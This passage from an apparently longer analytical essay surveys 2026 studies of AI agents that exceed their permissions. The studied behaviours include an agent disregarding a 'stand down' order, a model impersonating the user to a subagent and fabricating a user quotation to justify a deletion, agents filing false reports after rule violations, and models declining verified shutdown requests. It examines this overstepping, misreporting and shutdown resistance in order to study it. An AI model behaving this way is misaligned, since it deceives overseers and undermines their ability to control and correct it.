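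Some mistakes about permission look self-serving but probably aren't. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) examined agents that keep a written memory of who has authorised what. When the experimenters copied the agent's own action log back into its history for three rounds, the memory gained 171 records of permission based only on that log, compared with 4 in a control. But unauthorised actions rose by less than 3 percentage points, while legitimate actions ended up 14.3 points below the control. In cybersecurity tasks, the memory also lost real permissions. A motive to get the work done would not explain those losses, so most of this looks like error.

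*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent had general instructions to be resourceful and a specific order not to install a certain tool. After reading some forwarded material, it disregarded the order. It later explained that the size of the benefits "surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". This was a prediction about its overseers based on how much there was to gain. The inference has some basis, because people do change their minds when they learn of a large benefit, but the agent could have asked. The paper attributes the failure to conflicting instructions, and the agent may have constructed its explanation after the fact.

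Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions from the company's internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

In one case, a user wrote only "post", and a subagent working under the model refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. The model reasoned that a new subagent might treat its opening prompt as the user's own instruction. It then started one with a message in which it posed as the user, by name, and falsely said that the user had written the review. An automatic permission check blocked the command. The model's reasoning included the reason for the refusal, so this is misreporting by one agent to another. The model's forecast of what the user wanted may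 still have been accurate, since the user might well have approved.

In another case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and it invented a quotation from the user beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please". The deletion would have freed computing power that the experiment needed. The false quotation could be deliberate misreporting or a convenient mistake, and language models also invent quotations that serve no purpose. For example, when asked to count consecutive alerts that received no human response, the model made up a user's name, claimed that this user had congratulated it, and reset the count. Anthropic describes this as erratic behaviour. The scheduling agent's q would depend on a similar record of human responses, so even an error with no motive could corrupt it.

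These are isolated cases, and there were no matching runs in which the model had less to gain, so they cannot establish a motive. The rate also includes only the cases that monitoring caught. Anthropic says the model may be slightly more inclined than Claude Mythos 5 to distort a user's intent when instructing subagents, but that changes to its safeguards and instructions could explain the difference. The figures are for a model that Anthropic upgraded on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

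### False beliefs and false reports

An agent that exceeds its permissions may have misunderstood them, or it may have understood them and then misreported what it did. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) presents a benchmark for studying the difference. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or a message from an owner. That fact permits a critical action in one version and forbids it in the other. The benchmark counts a violation as informed if the agent had seen the deciding fact before the violation. It then compares the agent's final report with the log of what happened.

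| Agent | Violations after seeing the deciding fact | False reports after such a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

Gemma-4 broke the rules most often but was the least likely to lie about it. It may have misunderstood what it was permitted to do, or it may have disregarded the limits, and the table does not show which. Muse broke the rules less than a quarter as often, but about 2 percent of its episodes ended in a violation with a false report, roughly three times Gemma-4's share.

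In many of the cases that ended in a false report, the agent acted, then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. When it was refused, it reported that it had been unable to complete the action. The scheduling agent would do the equivalent if it withheld the report, asked whether it could do so, was refused, and recorded that it had complied. Across 1,081 informed violations, 70 percent of those in which the agent asked for permission after acting led to a false report, compared with 8 percent of the others.

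Forgetting explains little of the false reporting. When Fayyazi and colleagues inserted the true activity log just before the agent wrote its report, the share of false reports in these sequences fell only from 80 to 71 percent. This is the best evidence of misreporting in any of these studies, because the agent had the accurate information when it wrote the report.

It is harder to establish whether an agent knew beforehand that an action was forbidden. The researchers trained a probe of the agents' internal activity to tell a forbidden action from the same action when permitted. Read just before each action, the probe ranked a violating action above a non-violating one 94 percent of the time. The researchers interpret its output as the agent's belief that the action is unauthorised, but monitors that read only the text did about as well at that point. The probe may therefore be detecting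 only that the context contains a prohibition, rather than a belief that guides the agent.

Fayyazi and colleagues also examined recorded customer-service tasks performed by four older commercial models. The agents made 227 changes that broke policy, and before 26 percent of them they told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. They never did so before the 667 permitted changes. Fayyazi and colleagues call this fabricating the authorisation. However, an agent that honestly misread the booking date would produce the same pattern, because the mistake would lead it to break the policy, while a permitted change needs no false claim to look permitted. Testing for a motive would require checking whether agents equally often make the opposite mistake and refuse changes that the policy allows.

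### Reasons for not stopping

*ShutdownMod* tested shutdown itself by inserting requests to stop into recorded work by agents and giving seven models a way to check whether a request carried the operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply with 0.8 percent of requests in coding tasks (SWE-bench), 3.6 percent in command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and 1.4 percent in recorded developer conversations (SWE-chat). A separate model then sorted the reasons the models gave.

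| Main stated reason, as a share of non-compliant responses | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Only suspicion of the request involves a judgement about what the overseers want, and that judgement could be an honest error. Suspicion also has a legitimate use in rejecting fake requests. In a separate test, the experimenters planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Qwen 3.8, which produced most of the suspicious responses, stopped for none of the 32 fakes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

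But few of the suspicious agents used the signature check. They may have preferred not to know the result, like the scheduling agent when it avoids the duty roster, or they may have overlooked or distrusted the check. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 percent early in the recorded work to 2.9 percent near the end, mostly because it expressed suspicion less often. If Qwen were suspicious because it wanted to finish the task, one might expect its suspicion to grow as the end approached.

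Other refusals involve no false forecast. In the developer conversations, 60.8 percent of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a request in one of the coding tasks and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its fix. It could have predicted its overseers' decision perfectly and still not stopped. An accurate baseline estimate protects the overseers only if the agent also gives their decision enough weight. Some non-compliance was more innocent, with the model agreeing to stop but choosing the command for postponing. This happened in 18.5 percent of the non-compliant cases from the developer conversations.

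*ShutdownMod* cautions that these labels do not establish why an agent continued, and the experiments on estimates and hints support this caution. Claude models wrote that they were ignoring a bet while their answers moved towards the side it favoured, and other models followed hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. An agent's stated reason may be an accurate account, a rationalisation or a false report.

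An agent's stated probability can be just as uninformative about what it will do. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about unpredictable events. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 percentage points, while the rate at which they committed to a decision moved by 48 points. An engineer who checked only the scheduling agent's stated q could see it stay at 0.40 and miss a large change in how often the agent withheld its reports.
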